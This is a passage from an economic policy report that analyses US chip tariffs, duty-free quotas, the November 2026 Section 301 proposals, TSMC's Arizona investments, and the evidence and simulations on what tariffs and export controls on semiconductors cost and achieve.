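The Korea Times reported that Lutnick confirmed the general approach on 2 September and compared it with the policy for medicines, which gave relief to drugmakers that built plants in the United States.

Taiwan negotiated a version of this in a memorandum it signed with the United States in January 2026. A Taiwanese company that builds a US chip plant may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duty during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. A company planning to make 100,000 wafers a year in Arizona could bring in 250,000 a year duty-free while it builds. This partly solves the timing problem, because buyers get untaxed chips before the plant opens.

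However, a fixed quota does not grow with demand. Suppose a company's quota covers all its imports in the first year, and its imports then double every year. With a 25% tariff on everything above the quota, it would pay an average duty of 12.5% in the second year and almost 19% in the third. It could avoid this by promising more factories, as the policy intends, but only if it could build them as fast as demand for AI chips grows.

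The government already uses a similar system for polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make solar cells and chips. Duties on polysilicon and products made from it took effect on 4 December 2026. If the Commerce Department approves a company's plan to move production to the United States, the company can claim relief for the quantities and products listed in the plan, according to Newsroom America.

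On 26 November, Taiwan's government said that the United States had not yet issued the wider chip tariff and that Taiwan had secured preferential terms in advance (台灣好新聞, *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果 政院：台稅率為最低級別「15％不疊加」*, 2026). Those terms matter more to Taiwan than its general tariff rate because semiconductors and electronics make up more than 70% of its exports to the United States.

### The Section 301 proposals of November 2026

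On 25 November, the USTR proposed excess-capacity tariffs of 15% for Taiwan, or 25% if Taiwan does not satisfy Washington in further talks. The proposed 20% tariff on China would come on top of the roughly 25% in duties from Trump's first term, and would rise to 40% if the US-China trade truce collapsed, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The truce expires on 10 January 2027.

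The Taiwan proposal would spare nearly all the important parts of an AI server. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, goes through the draft list by customs code:

| Goods from Taiwan | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Complete servers, laptops, processing units and storage | Exempt |
| Circuit boards and other computer parts | Exempt |
| Network switches and routers | Exempt |
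| Processors, memory and other chips | Exempt |
| Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers shipped separately | Exempt only for civil aircraft |

The USTR's report on Taiwan describes the effects of Taiwan's industrial policy as especially clear in electronics, semiconductors and communications, but the proposed tariff would exempt most Taiwanese exports in those fields.

The list would also penalise companies that assemble servers in the United States. A complete rack from Taiwan, including its power supplies and fans, would enter without this duty, but an American assembler that imported the same parts separately would pay 15% on them. If the assembler sells a server for $100 and spends $8 on these taxed parts and $82 on exempt ones, its value added is $10, and the tariff would cost it $1.20, or 12% of that. The USTR has not yet made a finding on Mexico, so a factory there could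 put Taiwanese parts into a server bound for Texas without paying the new duty.

The USTR may still correct this. It is accepting written comments until 5 January 2027 and will open hearings on 25 January. As of 3 December it had made no final decision.

### Arizona and the investment pledges

TSMC's expansion in Arizona is the best example supporting Lutnick's argument that tariff threats can attract factories. The timing of the company's announcements partly indicates why it made them.

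| Announcement | Total planned investment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | No chip subsidy law and no threat of a chip tariff |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Four months after Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | The government offers TSMC $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Trump threatens chip tariffs as demand for AI chips surges |

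The threat of chip tariffs cannot explain the first $65 billion of TSMC's investment in Arizona. It may explain part of the remaining $100 billion, which TSMC announced at the White House weeks after Trump had threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips. TSMC attributed the decision to demand from its American customers. The company had reasons to play down American pressure, because many people in Taiwan feared losing their most important industry. But the demand was real, since Nvidia, Apple and AMD had all agreed to use the Arizona plants.

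TSMC has also built or started plants in Japan and Germany, where the governments offered large subsidies and made no tariff threats. Subsidies and nearby customers can therefore move some chipmaking without tariffs. But these plants are smaller and were planned for older kinds of chips, so a tariff threat may have mattered more in persuading TSMC to bring its best technology to Arizona.

Subsidies may also have influenced the timing of the latest plant. TSMC scheduled the groundbreaking for 4 December 2026 and Trump planned to speak there, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026). Construction has to begin by 31 December to qualify for the 35% investment tax credit, which would be worth up to $7 billion on a $20 billion factory. The deadline gave TSMC a clear reason to start by then, though it might have done so anyway.

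The trade deals include much larger promises, such as Japan's $550 billion and the $250 billion of direct investment that Taiwanese companies pledged in the January memorandum. These totals are poor evidence of what tariffs have achieved, because they may include projects that companies had already planned and governments have an interest in announcing large numbers. The threat of tariffs may still encourage governments to keep these promises. Taiwan's fallback rate of 25%, for example, gives its government a reason to meet its commitments.

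Tariff threats probably made the 2025 expansion larger or faster, while subsidies and demand explain most of what came before it. Nobody can separate their effects precisely, because all three were present by 2025. TSMC's plants also started before the government had charged a general tariff on advanced chips, so they are not evidence of what such a tariff would add.

The new plants will not supply much of the hardware that American companies are buying now. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. It plans to start production at the second in 2027 and at the third by the end of the decade. If a plant started in December 2026 took as long as the first one, it would begin production around the middle of 2030. TSMC's experience in Arizona should shorten that time, but not to a few months.

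TSMC sent its first Arizona-made AI chips to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Until American plants can package chips in large quantities, a blockade of Taiwan would still stop much of the supply from Arizona.

Server assembly could move sooner, since it does not need a chip factory's specialised machines and clean rooms. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn and Wistron would build AI servers in Texas and increase production within 12 to 15 months. A tariff on servers is therefore easier to justify than one on chips, because buyers would not have to wait until 2030 for an American alternative. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* argues that American companies have moved their computing supply chain out of China but have not brought it home, and puts the imported share of American servers above 95%.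 The coalition favours tariffs, but it is right that they give companies little reason to assemble servers in Texas if servers from Taiwan and Mexico enter duty-free. The proposed duties on separately shipped power supplies and fans would even give companies a reason to assemble servers abroad.

Lutnick expects American plants to make half of the chips the country uses, up from less than 2% when Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*. The article gives no date for reaching that share. The January proclamation put the starting share at about 10%. Reaching half would mean a fivefold increase if that figure is right, or more than a 25-fold increase if the share was below 2%. Neither starting figure is specific to AI chips.

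### What the exemptions suggest about cost

The administration has spared much of the country's AI hardware from the emergency tariffs, the January chip tariff, the revised metal tariffs, the forced-labour duties and the November proposals. It has done so while arguing that chip imports threaten national security.

The stated reasons for the exemptions show that cost was a concern. In the January proclamation, Trump wrote of using imported chips where they "accelerate AI innovation in the United States". According to 羅, the Taiwan proposal exempts goods that the United States cannot easily get elsewhere and goods on which a tariff could hurt the whole economy. Officials would have had less reason to exempt American buyers if they had believed that foreign suppliers would absorb the tariff.

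The exemptions do not show how large the officials think the cost would be. Large technology companies lobby hard, and an administration may exempt them even if a tariff would be good for the country. It may also be holding back the tariff as a bargaining tool while it negotiates investment. In that case, it means the exemptions to be temporary, which would fit the reports that the January exemptions might not carry over.

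But each exemption also makes the tariff threat less believable, because a chipmaker deciding whether to build in Arizona may expect the government to extend the exemptions again.

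## Simulated costs of chip tariffs and chip export bans

Exemptions have kept a broad American tariff on AI hardware from taking effect, and American companies have never faced a complete ban on selling chips to China. Estimates of what either policy would cost therefore come from simulations. Industry groups produced or paid for several of the best-known.

Most of the simulations are simple enough to check by hand. They start with a shock, either a higher price from a tariff or a lost market from a ban. The modellers then assume how far companies would cut investment or research, and use a multiplier to convert that cut into lost output or jobs. The table compares CCIA's tariff model with the ban model in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington.

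| Step | 25% tariff on data-centre hardware (CCIA) | Complete ban on chip sales to China (ITIF) |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Data centres cost 15.6% more | US chip companies lose 24% of their revenue |
| Assumed response | Companies cancel, delay or move 20% of planned investment | Research spending also falls by 24% |
| Multiplier | Each dollar of lost investment costs a dollar of GDP | Each lost chip job costs 5.7 jobs elsewhere |

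### CCIA's estimate for data centres

CCIA represents technology companies that would pay the tariff. The June 2026 version of its estimate starts from a McKinsey projection that US data centres will cost $2.7 trillion between 2025 and 2030. Removing 2025 leaves $2.25 trillion over five years. By CCIA's calculation, cloud companies that pay from their own cash make up 60% of this investment and would drop, delay or move 10% of their plans. Developers that borrow make up 30% and would drop, delay or move 40%. Other builders make up the remaining 10% and would drop, delay or move 20%. The affected investment totals $450 billion, or 20% of the five-year total. That is $90 billion a year, or 0.29% of GDP.

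The job figure comes from Okun's law, a rule of thumb that the unemployment rate rises by half a percentage point when output falls 1% below its potential. A 0.29% loss of output therefore adds about 0.14 points to the unemployment rate, or 243,000 people in a labour force of 170 million.

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) doubled the estimate in October. It puts $900 billion of investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk, which is $180 billion a year, 0.56% of GDP and 474,000 jobs. The effective tax is still 15.6%. CCIA changed the years and the GDP and labour force figures, but the estimate rose mainly because it expects more investment. If it still assumes that the tariff would cut investment by 20%, planned investment must have doubled to about $4.5 trillion.

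That 20% is the weakest part of the model. CCIA explains why borrowers would cut more than cloud companies, but it does not derive the three rates from past changes in cost. The table applies other rates to the October figures.

| Response | Cloud companies | Borrowers | Others | Total investment lost | Cost per year | Share of GDP | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5% | 20% | 10% | 10% | $90 billion | 0.28% | 237,000 |
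| CCIA's | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20% | $180 billion | 0.56% | 474,000 |
| Stronger | 20% | 60% | 40% | 34% | $306 billion | 0.95% | 806,000 |

A 25% tariff would raise costs by 15.6%, so companies with fixed budgets would buy 13.5% less. CCIA's rate of 20% is not extreme, since it implies that they would also trim their budgets somewhat. But its figures for smaller tariffs fit poorly with its reasoning. It expects a 10% tariff, which would raise costs by 6.2%, to do half the damage of a 25% tariff. If borrowers drop out because a 15.6% increase uses up their profit margin, a 6.2% increase should leave most of them in business.

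CCIA probably overstates how much GDP is lost when investment falls. It counts 65 cents of each lost dollar of investment as American output, including the profit that companies such as Nvidia earn on chips made abroad. It multiplies this by 1.7 for knock-on effects, which gives $1.10, and rounds down to a dollar. But while AI chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the unwanted chips to other buyers and keep its profit. By using the 1.7 multiplier, CCIA also assumes that the workers and equipment would otherwise be idle. Yet it cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the data centres planned for 2026 face delays because supplies are short. If the tariff stopped one project, its transformers and electricians would be available for a delayed one.

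The model's national accounts also omit the revenue from the duty. A 15.6% tax would raise about $112 billion a year for the Treasury from the $3.6 trillion of investment that would still go ahead. Builders would pay that money, but the government could spend it or use it to cut other taxes.

CCIA also models the harshest version of the policy, a tariff with no relief, but the administration's reported plan would give companies duty-free quotas in return for building factories in the United States. If the quotas covered half of the imported hardware, the effective tax would fall to 7.8%.

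The effect on the AI race depends on whether a lost project is cancelled, delayed or moved abroad. A cancelled data centre reduces American compute permanently, while a delayed one reduces it temporarily. One that moves to Canada still gives an American company its compute, but under another government's laws. If all 20% were cancelled, the five-to-one lead in the earlier two-country example would shrink to four to one. If half of that 20% instead moved to friendly countries and still counted as American compute, the lead would be 4.5 to one.

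### Two other tariff models

CSIS, in work also funded by CCIA, calculated only the extra cost and did not predict how investment would respond. It estimates that 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centres goes on chips, most of them already inside servers or storage equipment. It finds that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.44 trillion to the $2.7 trillion build-out. That is about the value of every chip in the build-out, but CSIS puts the imported share at 60%, and taxing only that share would add about $860 billion. A 25% tariff would raise the cost of a data centre by 13% if it applied to all the chips and by 8% if it applied only to the imported share, both below CCIA's 15.6%.

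The CSIS scenarios are more useful for comparing exemptions. Exempting bare chips but taxing servers would remove only about a fifth of the burden, because most imported chips arrive inside other products. Exempting companies that have committed to manufacturing in the United States would remove nearly all of it, because those companies include Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud providers.

ITIF modelled a tariff on bare chips for the whole economy. The calculation in ITIF's *Short-Circuited* (2025) has four steps:

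1. A 25% tariff raises the average duty on imported chips by about 22 percentage points.
2. ITIF treats this as a 22% rise in the price of all computing and communications equipment. Demand falls by 1.15% for each 1% rise in price, so purchases fall by about a quarter. Applied to $46.3 billion of chip imports, that is $11.8 billion.
3. The lost purchases equal 3% of the country's stock of such equipment, which ITIF puts at $396 billion.
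4. A stock that is 1% smaller lowers GDP by 0.06%, so the economy grows by 0.18 percentage points less in the first year.

By the tenth year, the annual loss of growth reaches 0.76 percentage points. The update, ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), estimates a loss of 0.19 points in the first year and 0.60 in the tenth, by which time GDP would be 3.9%, or $1.6 trillion, lower than without the tariffs. The long-run loss of growth is smaller than in the 2025 estimate mainly because ITIF now assumes that equipment wears out more slowly.

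These long-run figures are not reliable. In the update, ITIF says the tariff would shrink the stock of equipment by 13.8% in its first year. The number can be reproduced by letting 22.8% of the stock wear out and adding only the $35.6 billion of chips that Americans would still import. The same calculation without a tariff gives a fall of 10.7%. Most of the decline therefore comes from leaving out the other purchases that replace old equipment, not from the tariff. The annual losses then seem to grow because ITIF divides the missing purchases by an ever smaller stock.

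ITIF's own multiplier suggests that GDP would fall by at most about 1.6%, less than half of ITIF's figure. That would be the eventual loss if the tariff permanently cut purchases by 26%, which would leave the stock 26% smaller. Even this assumes that a chip tariff raises the price of a whole laptop or server by the same percentage, although chips are only part of its cost.

The model is also of little use for understanding AI, because it covers only $48.1 billion of chip imports in 2025 and leaves out servers. The United States imported three times that value of processing units in the first half of 2026.

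### Simulated export bans

In 2024, the world bought $630.5 billion of chips, China accounted for 24% of that, and American companies supplied 50.7% of what China bought. From these figures, ITIF calculates that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American companies $77 billion a year in revenue. American chip companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on research, so research spending would fall by about $14 billion. ITIF also assumes that employment falls in line with revenue, so the industry would lose more than 80,000 jobs, and almost 500,000 would be lost elsewhere.

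This ban is much broader than any actual control because it covers the simple chips in cars and washing machines as well as AI processors. ITIF's mildest case, in which a list of barred buyers costs American companies 10% of their Chinese sales, reduces revenue by about $8 billion and research by a little over $1 billion.

The ban also fails in ITIF's model, because foreign suppliers replace all of the lost sales. South Korean companies gain $21 billion, European companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion and Chinese companies only $9 billion. ITIF assumes that Washington does not use its rule against foreign products made with American technology. This is equivalent to 100% leakage in the two-country example, so the model's assumptions guarantee that the ban has a cost and no benefit. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a ban on memory chips that South Korea would go on selling,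 but they are a poor fit for advanced AI chips, which depend on American designs and on a few foreign factories that American rules can reach.

The model rests on the argument that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for research. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* says the American market alone is too small. But a ban on sales to China would still leave American companies with the other three-quarters of world demand. ITIF does support controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines, which it thinks are harder for China to replace.

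*How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan 2020), an older study, followed the same logic in more detail. Varas and Varadarajan worked at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and the American chip industry's trade association commissioned the study. They divided the market into 32 kinds of chip and asked how easily Chinese buyers could replace American suppliers of each. They assumed that buyers would replace 50% to 100% of their American purchases where a non-American company already had at least 10% of the world market, and none where American companies had more than 90%. Established alternatives existed for 73% of Chinese demand.

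They ran two scenarios from a 2018 base, when American companies earned $226 billion and had 48% of the world market:

- If Washington kept its existing restrictions on Huawei and other listed companies, revenue would fall to $190 billion and the American share to 40%. Research spending would fall by 13% to 25%.
- If Washington banned all chip sales to China, revenue would fall to $143 billion and the share to 30%. Research spending would fall by 30% to 60%, and South Korea would soon become the world leader.

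In the first scenario, the restrictions directly caused only $8 billion of the $36 billion in lost revenue. Another $19 billion disappeared because Chinese companies that faced no restrictions switched suppliers as a precaution. In both scenarios, lower research spending then made American chips less competitive, which reduced sales further.

### The forecasts and what chip companies earned

American chip companies have done far better than BCG's first scenario predicted, even though Washington kept the restrictions and made them much stricter from October 2022.

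| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BCG: US share of the world market with the 2019–2020 restrictions | 40% within three to five years | 50.4% in 2024 |
| BCG: US research spending in the same scenario | $30–35 billion a year | $56.2 billion in 2024 |
| ITIF: revenue of all US chip companies in 2029 without a ban | $396 billion | Nvidia alone was earning at a rate of $463 billion a year by autumn 2026 |

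BCG based its estimates of dollar losses on the 2018 market, so the share is the fairest comparison. The second scenario remains untested, because American companies were still selling tens of billions of dollars of chips to China in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, nevertheless used it to forecast that a complete break would cost American companies $95 billion of revenue in 2027, or 13% of the world market. That implies a market of about $730 billion, but world sales had already reached $792 billion in 2025.

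Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres supplied about 93% of it, and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, which has an extra week, assuming no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres.

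The controls may still have cost Nvidia money. The forecasters did not anticipate the AI boom, and Nvidia might have earned even more by selling to China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, which would have added 11% to what Nvidia earned. The loss is smaller if Nvidia could not have made the extra chips, since each sale to China would then have replaced a sale to someone else.

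The results are stronger evidence against the assumed link between revenue and research. Nvidia gave its shareholders $28.1 billion that quarter, twice what ITIF expects the American industry to cut from a year's research under a complete ban, so it has no need to cut research for lack of cash. It expects operating expenses of about $11 billion in the next quarter. Even if all of that were research, it would be less than 9% of revenue, about half of ITIF's 17.7%. A smaller potential market might still make some projects less attractive, and companies with thinner profits than Nvidia's may have to cut research when they lose Chinese customers.

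### Security and substitution

The official justification for chip tariffs in the Federal Register is security of supply, but neither CCIA nor ITIF estimates its value. If the chance of losing Taiwan's chips is 5% a year and the tariff costs $180 billion a year, the factories it brings would have to prevent a loss of at least $3.6 trillion, more than a tenth of American GDP, for the tariff to be worthwhile. With the weaker investment response, the threshold is $1.8 trillion, and counting the tariff revenue as a gain would lower it further. A blockade could plausibly do that much damage, but factories that open around 2030 would offer no protection before then, and subsidies might bring the same factories at a lower cost to AI companies.

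The ban models have a similar gap because they include American companies' losses but give no value to slowing a rival. Someone who thinks a year's lead in AI could decide a war would find losing $14 billion of research acceptable, while someone who expects China to buy the same chips from South Korea would find no loss worthwhile.

Substitution over time could change the results for both instruments. CCIA assumes that the United States will import 80% of its computing equipment throughout the period. CSIS cites projections that American chipmaking capacity will triple between 2022 and 2032. If the import share fell to 60%, the effective tax would fall from 15.6% to 11.7%. But CSIS says this growth in capacity depends on Congress extending and expanding subsidies, so the new factories would lower the cost of a tariff but would not be a result of it.

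For bans, the models differ most on how fast China would replace American chips. Varas and Varadarajan thought a complete ban might eventually let China supply more than 85% of its own demand and over 30% of the world market, though South Korea and Taiwan had needed 15 to 20 years to become leaders in their parts of the industry. In ITIF's model, Chinese companies have only 7.3% of the world market ten years after a complete ban, about one percentage point more than without it. The effect is small because ITIF divides the lost American sales among foreign companies according to their 2022 market shares, and doesn't account for the possibility that a ban would make China's industry grow faster.

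## Company-level studies of export controls

Simulations of export bans have to assume how companies would respond. But the United States has restricted sales to particular Chinese companies since the late 1990s, so economists can measure what happened to those companies and their American suppliers.

### Comparing suppliers before and after

A list of barred buyers affects some American exporters and not others. If Washington restricts one Chinese phone maker, the American company that sells it radio chips loses a customer. A similar company that supplies a different phone maker does not. Economists compare how the two kinds of supplier change, a method called difference-in-differences:

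effect of the control = change at affected suppliers − change at unaffected suppliers

Suppose affected suppliers' revenue grows from $100 million to $105 million over three years, while unaffected suppliers' revenue grows from $100 million to $115 million. The affected suppliers earn about 9% less than if they had kept pace, and researchers attribute that gap to the export control. This attribution is correct only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the control, so researchers check whether they grew at the same rate in the years before it.

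The main study of this kind is *Securing Technological Leadership?* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Macchiavelli, who argued against export controls in the CSIS debate, is one of its four authors. The study looks up Chinese entities on three US lists in a database of suppliers and customers. Its share-price data cover 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which a listing affected one of 156 American suppliers. Its company accounts run from 2007 to 2022 and cover 655 exporters to China, 126 of which had a restricted customer. It compares each affected supplier with exporters of similar size in the same industry. The tariffs of 2018–2019 affected both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the results.

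### What American suppliers lost

The suppliers pulled back from China more than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Many suppliers probably decided the risk was too high, because an American exporter can be liable if its customer resells a product to a restricted company.

The affected American suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Over the next three years, their number of American customers did not change significantly, and Crosignani and colleagues found no shift towards Europe or allied countries in Asia. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests that foreign buyers may avoid American suppliers for fear of future restrictions. That is possible, but the result would be the same if new customers take more than three years to find.

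| Measure | Change at affected suppliers, relative to similar exporters |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Profit before interest and tax | −25% of its average level |
| Cash flow | −20% of its average level |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks also cut their term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods.

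The fall in revenue is surprisingly large given that Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of the average affected supplier's customers. Either the Chinese customers placed unusually large orders, or the estimate is somewhat high. The researchers may have raised the estimate by dropping 17 of the 156 suppliers from the results in the table. They dropped these suppliers because the first restriction on their customer was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. With those suppliers included, the results are in the same direction but less precise.

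Trade records also show a loss of sales. In the European Commission working paper *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) studied four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023 that applied to all buyers in China. They estimate that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21%, about as much as a 4% to 7% export tax would have. The effect looks mild because trade statistics combine advanced chips with the ordinary ones that the US still allows companies to sell.

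### Share prices and social losses

In the days around an announcement, an affected supplier's shares fell 2.5% more than their usual relationship with the market would predict. This shortfall averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion across all 156.

The $130 billion is an estimate of what shareholders expected to lose, which can differ from the cost to the country. Suppose a company would have sold a chip in China for $100, and a control leads it to sell the chip to an American data centre for $90. Its shareholders lose $10. If the chip is worth $97 to the data centre, the data centre gains $7, and the country loses $3. Some of the shareholders are also foreign, and their losses don't fall on the country.

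Share prices also reflect expectations, so if investors take a listing as a sign that more controls are coming, the price may fall by more than that listing alone costs the company. But share prices leave out the wages that laid-off workers lose and the taxes the government no longer collects. Like the simulations of export bans, they also don't measure the benefit of slowing a rival.

### How much restricted Chinese companies shrank

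Restricted Chinese companies found new suppliers faster than American companies found new customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number of suppliers overall. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue. However, the number of suppliers does not measure whether the new parts were as good as the American ones.

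In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that companies added to the Entity List had, on average over the next five years, 58% less revenue, 33% fewer employees and 36% less in assets than comparable companies. The listed companies' solvency ratios did not change significantly, so the researchers conclude that the controls shrink companies without forcing them out of business. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

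The evidence on survival is weak. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese entities had enough data, and each of those had at least three years of records after its listing, so the sample excludes companies that failed quickly. The fall in revenue may also overstate the damage to China as a whole. If a customer leaves a restricted company for an unrestricted Chinese competitor, the revenue gap between the two companies widens but China's total sales stay the same.

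Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found much smaller effects among companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. Assets fell by about 6% in the first year, but this effect disappeared under a second method. Income did not change significantly. They counted every traded company in a restricted business group as restricted, which probably diluted the effect. Government support may also have protected these companies, since their subsidies rose by about 23%.

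### Whether restrictions led to more innovation

Studies disagree even about whether export controls increase or reduce innovation. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared the patents of companies on the Entity List with those of similar Chinese companies. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also study the list.

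Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, examined an older rule with a better comparison group. In 2006 the US government proposed restricting exports of goods in 77 product categories that China's military might use. After a review, it dropped 18 categories and restricted the other 59 in 2007. The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

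| Study | Research | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Not the focus | −9.9%, or −14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | No significant change in spending | Not the focus |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Research intensity +16.58% | Little or negative effect on innovation output |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Increase | Increase |
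| Liu and colleagues | Spending +49.1% | +41.3% |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring research as a ratio. If a company spends $5 million on research and has $100 million of assets, its research intensity is 5%. If its assets fall by 6% and its research spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 5.3%. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that this explains the increases other studies found. But a 6% fall in assets would raise the ratio by only 6.4%, so it could not account for all of a 16.58% increase.

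The controls also restricted different things. The 2007 rule cut off imported goods, and companies could respond by developing their own. Related patent applications from Chinese suppliers of the same goods rose more than fourfold, probably from a low base. An Entity List designation can also end joint research. Cao and colleagues found that the whole fall in patents came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. By some measures, companies without such partners filed more patents.

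The 2007 rule cut affected Chinese companies' imports of the restricted products from all countries combined by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. But the US government chose which products to restrict mainly by their military importance. For the same reason, the Chinese government may have supported the companies that used those products, and some of the extra research might have happened without the rule.

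More patents do not necessarily mean better technology. A Chinese company that spends three years developing a substitute for an American component may file dozens of patents and still end up with a worse part than the one it used to import. To account for this, Cao and colleagues weight patents by how often later patents cite them, which makes the decline larger. But their citation data come from patents filed abroad, and a company that expects to lose its foreign customers has less reason to file there. According to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), only 1% of patents filed in China belong to families also filed in the United States.

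Productivity might be a better measure, but the productivity results also conflict. *美国实体清单制裁对我国上市公司全要素生产率的同群效应分析*, a Chinese study of publicly traded companies, found that productivity rose in industries the Entity List had affected. Hayakawa and Yang found that income per worker rose at restricted companies. In the MITRE study, revenue fell faster than employment, so income per worker fell.

Tariffs seem to affect Chinese innovation differently than export controls do. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese companies more exposed to US tariffs filed fewer patents, and that their patents became less similar to recent American ones. A tariff shrinks the market for a Chinese exporter's products, so the exporter gains less from developing new ones. An export control takes away the exporter's inputs but leaves its home market, and may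 protect that market for Chinese suppliers. This is an argument for tariffs as a way to slow a rival, but the companies that lose American sales are often not the ones that build AI.

### Lost sales and American research

ITIF argues that export controls weaken American chipmakers because lower sales in China leave them less money for research. The New York Fed study supports the first half of this argument, since affected suppliers lost revenue. Its main results on company accounts do not cover research spending, but capital spending held up even as profits fell.

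CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines the research spending, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading American and allied chip companies since 2017, and finds no substantial evidence of harm to innovation. By some measures, the companies affected by the October 2022 controls did better than the others. That does not mean the controls helped them, because the companies that made the restricted AI chips also gained most from the AI boom.

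Nvidia's accounts are also evidence against the argument. In the year to autumn 2026, its quarterly revenue rose by nearly five times the quarterly sales implied by Huang's estimate of the Chinese market, so lost Chinese sales cannot be leaving its research short of money.

Unlike Nvidia, most American suppliers do not have data centres waiting to buy what they can no longer sell to restricted customers. A company that sold radio chips to Huawei is one example. The restricted customers in the New York Fed study were mainly in telecommunications, transport and electronic equipment, and the company accounts it uses end in 2022. The argument that lost sales reduce research is therefore more plausible for such suppliers than for makers of AI chips, though it would become more plausible for Nvidia if the AI boom ended.

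Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, who replied to Macchiavelli in the CSIS debate, worry less about a company losing Huawei as a customer than about a foreign competitor making the sale instead. China would then get the technology anyway, and the competitor would gain the revenue.

Export controls can also reduce sales outside China. In June 2026 the Trump administration used them to bar all foreigners, including those in the United States, from Anthropic's leading AI models. In effect, Anthropic had to shut the models off worldwide. The administration withdrew the controls less than three weeks later. Lawfare describes such losses as an "export-control tax" on American companies.

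### Makers of chipmaking machines

Companies that make chipmaking machines, such as ASML, depend more than Nvidia on China, which is building many new chip factories. The AI boom helps them less directly because their sales depend on how many factories chipmakers equip, not on the price of each chip.

So far, however, the controls seem to have increased the combined equipment sales of the other main producing economies to China. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant change in American equipment exports to China up to August 2024, while exports from the other main producers rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. Exports from the European Union rose by 139% and those from Japan by 65%, while Taiwan's fell. The export category includes pumps, filters and fans as well as lithography machines, so these figures do not show how many of the most advanced machines China obtained.

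Chinese chipmakers probably bought machines early because they expected tighter restrictions. Early buying raises the toolmakers' revenue at first but may reduce it later. If a chipmaker needs 100 machines over five years and buys 60 of them in the first two, its purchases fall from 30 a year to about 13. A study whose data end in 2024 may therefore include the increase but not the later decline.

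The toolmakers' sales to China pay for research in Europe, Japan and the United States, but the machines they sell also help China make its own chips for years. The argument about research funding therefore conflicts with the purpose of the controls. Losing sales to China would hurt the toolmakers more than it hurts Nvidia, and it would also deny China something harder to replace than Nvidia's chips.

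### China's AI and its earlier plans

These studies measure revenue, jobs, patents and suppliers, not compute or the quality of AI models, so they don't show whether the controls slowed Chinese AI. They also report averages, though a few companies matter far more than the rest. Huawei raised its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang, even though the restrictions hurt its sales badly. If Huawei succeeds in making AI chips, the decline of many smaller companies will hardly affect the race.

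The comparison also works poorly for the controls that matter most to AI. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. These rules also apply to companies that were never on a list, so comparing them with listed companies misses any effect the rules have on both groups.

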